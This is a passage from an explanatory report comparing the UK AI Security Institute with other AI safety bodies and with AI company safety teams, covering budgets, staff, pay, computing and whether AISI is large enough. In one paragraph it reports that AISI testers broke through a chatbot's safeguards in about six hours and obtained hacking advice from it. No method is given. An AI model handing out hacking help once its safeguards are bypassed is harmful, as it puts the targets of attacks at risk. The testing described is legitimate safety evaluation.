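The office's budget is even harder to establish. Transformer cited the €46.5 million figure from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, and it is unclear whether it covers one year or several. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission planned no extra money for the office in the EU's 2021–2027 budget and ran it under its digital department's plan. Like AISI's, the office's costs are therefore hard to separate from those of a larger body. At £41 million a year, it would be the second best funded organisation in the table, but if the sum covers several years, its annual funding could be close to the US centre's.

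The EU office has much stronger legal powers than AISI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and authorities in each member state enforce other parts of the law. If "AI safety body" includes everyone who enforces AI safety rules, the EU system as a whole may well be larger than AISI, though no count of its staff has been found.

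### Why AISI grew larger

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, while the US centre requires American citizenship and the EU office requires citizenship of a member state. Transformer also found informal pressure in Brussels to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Some candidates took other jobs while waiting months for a decision.

Pay explains part of the gap with Brussels but little of the gap with Washington. AISI staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The Star. The EU office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 (about £41,000 to £90,000) in 2025, though its staff pay little tax. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 (about £146,000) in 2025, almost the same as AISI's limit. The US centre could therefore offer similar salaries, but its budget would not cover many of them.

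### Institutes that work as networks

Several of the smaller institutes pay for only part of the work done in their name. India's institute is a hub whose partner universities and companies carry out the projects. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University and South Korea's at a public electronics research institute, while Canada's works with CIFAR. If a university pays the researchers, the country spends more than the institute's budget shows.

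Counting the contributions of Singapore's partners is unlikely to change the ranking, because they would have to total about nine times the Singapore institute's own budget to bring it level with AISI. Counting partners would also mean counting AISI's grant holders.

China is the main gap in the comparison. The Star lists it among the countries with a similar institute, but without a budget or headcount for that institute, nobody can rule out that it is larger than AISI. A more careful claim would be that AISI is the largest such body for which figures exist.

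### Computing access

AISI's share of Britain's public supercomputers is unpublished, and no comparable figure has been found for any other institute. Other governments could also give their institutes time on bigger machines than Isambard-AI.

IFP's work gives a rough idea of how much computing such an institute needs. It put the cost of a fully equipped US centre at up to $84 million a year, allowing 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs for computing and another 10 per cent for contractors and grants. That implies about $71 million for staff and overheads and $5.7 million (£4.3 million) for computing, which is close to a tenth of Isambard-AI's yearly building cost. If AISI's share of Isambard-AI is anywhere near a tenth, it has roughly the computing that IFP thought the US centre needed.

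### Independent testers and AI companies

AISI also works alongside private testers such as METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves. No figures for METR's staff or budget in 2026 have turned up, so the two cannot be ranked. IFP assumed six to ten technical staff for each member of support staff and described this ratio as typical of both METR and AISI, but only about half of AISI's 200 people are technical. IFP may have left out AISI's policy and national security staff, who brief ministers and work with other agencies. Comparing AISI's total headcount with a non-profit's therefore overstates the relative size of AISI's testing team.

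The two kinds of organisation also share tools. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent testers use it. This reduces how much testing software each of them has to build.

The gap with the AI companies is much wider, although no 2026 headcounts or computing budgets for their safety teams have turned up either. Anthropic's operating expenses are over $12 billion a year. If it spent 1 per cent of that on safety research, it would spend about £90 million, one and a half times AISI's planned budget. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. At that salary, AISI's £60 million would pay for about 80 people and leave nothing for computing.

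The companies have more money than AISI, and their safety researchers can also study how a model was trained. The Star reported that AISI's researchers do not receive that information. Even an outside team of the same size would therefore learn less. However, a company's safety team spends much of its effort on making products behave well, which is not AISI's job, and it cannot independently check its own employer.

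### Whether AISI is large enough

One argument that AISI is large enough is that a tester needs to find only one way through a model's safeguards, while the company has to close them all. In May 2026 The Star reported that AISI's testers had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice from it. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Companies take these findings seriously enough to publish them. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the US centre found.

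IFP's estimate also suggests that AISI is about the right size, but this is weak evidence because IFP checked its figures against staffing at AISI, which partly explains why they agree. The $84 million IFP proposed for the US centre is worth £63 million, almost the same as AISI's planned budget. At IFP's own cost per employee, it would pay for about 185 people, close to AISI's 200. The centre would use the money to build and run tests, follow foreign models and help write international standards, a range of work similar to AISI's.

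The opposing case is that finding a flaw is much easier than showing that a model is safe. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers have to try thoroughly to elicit it, in many fields and with large amounts of computing power. AISI itself warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyber-attack and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). With a fixed budget, AISI has to choose between testing a few abilities thoroughly and many lightly.

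Demands on AISI's staff are also growing. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, so other governments have fewer public alternatives to AISI's results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge AISI to have been highly effective, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff and think it should not become a research funder. But they also want it to help build up Britain's private testing industry and take on new research topics, which would need many of the same people.

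AISI therefore seems large enough to find serious flaws in the most important models, but too small to give governments much assurance that a model has no others. The additional £120 million should let it test more thoroughly, but would not guarantee its access to new models. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, but had no legal power to insist on it. The EU AI Office has that power, though it has fewer than half as many technical safety staff.
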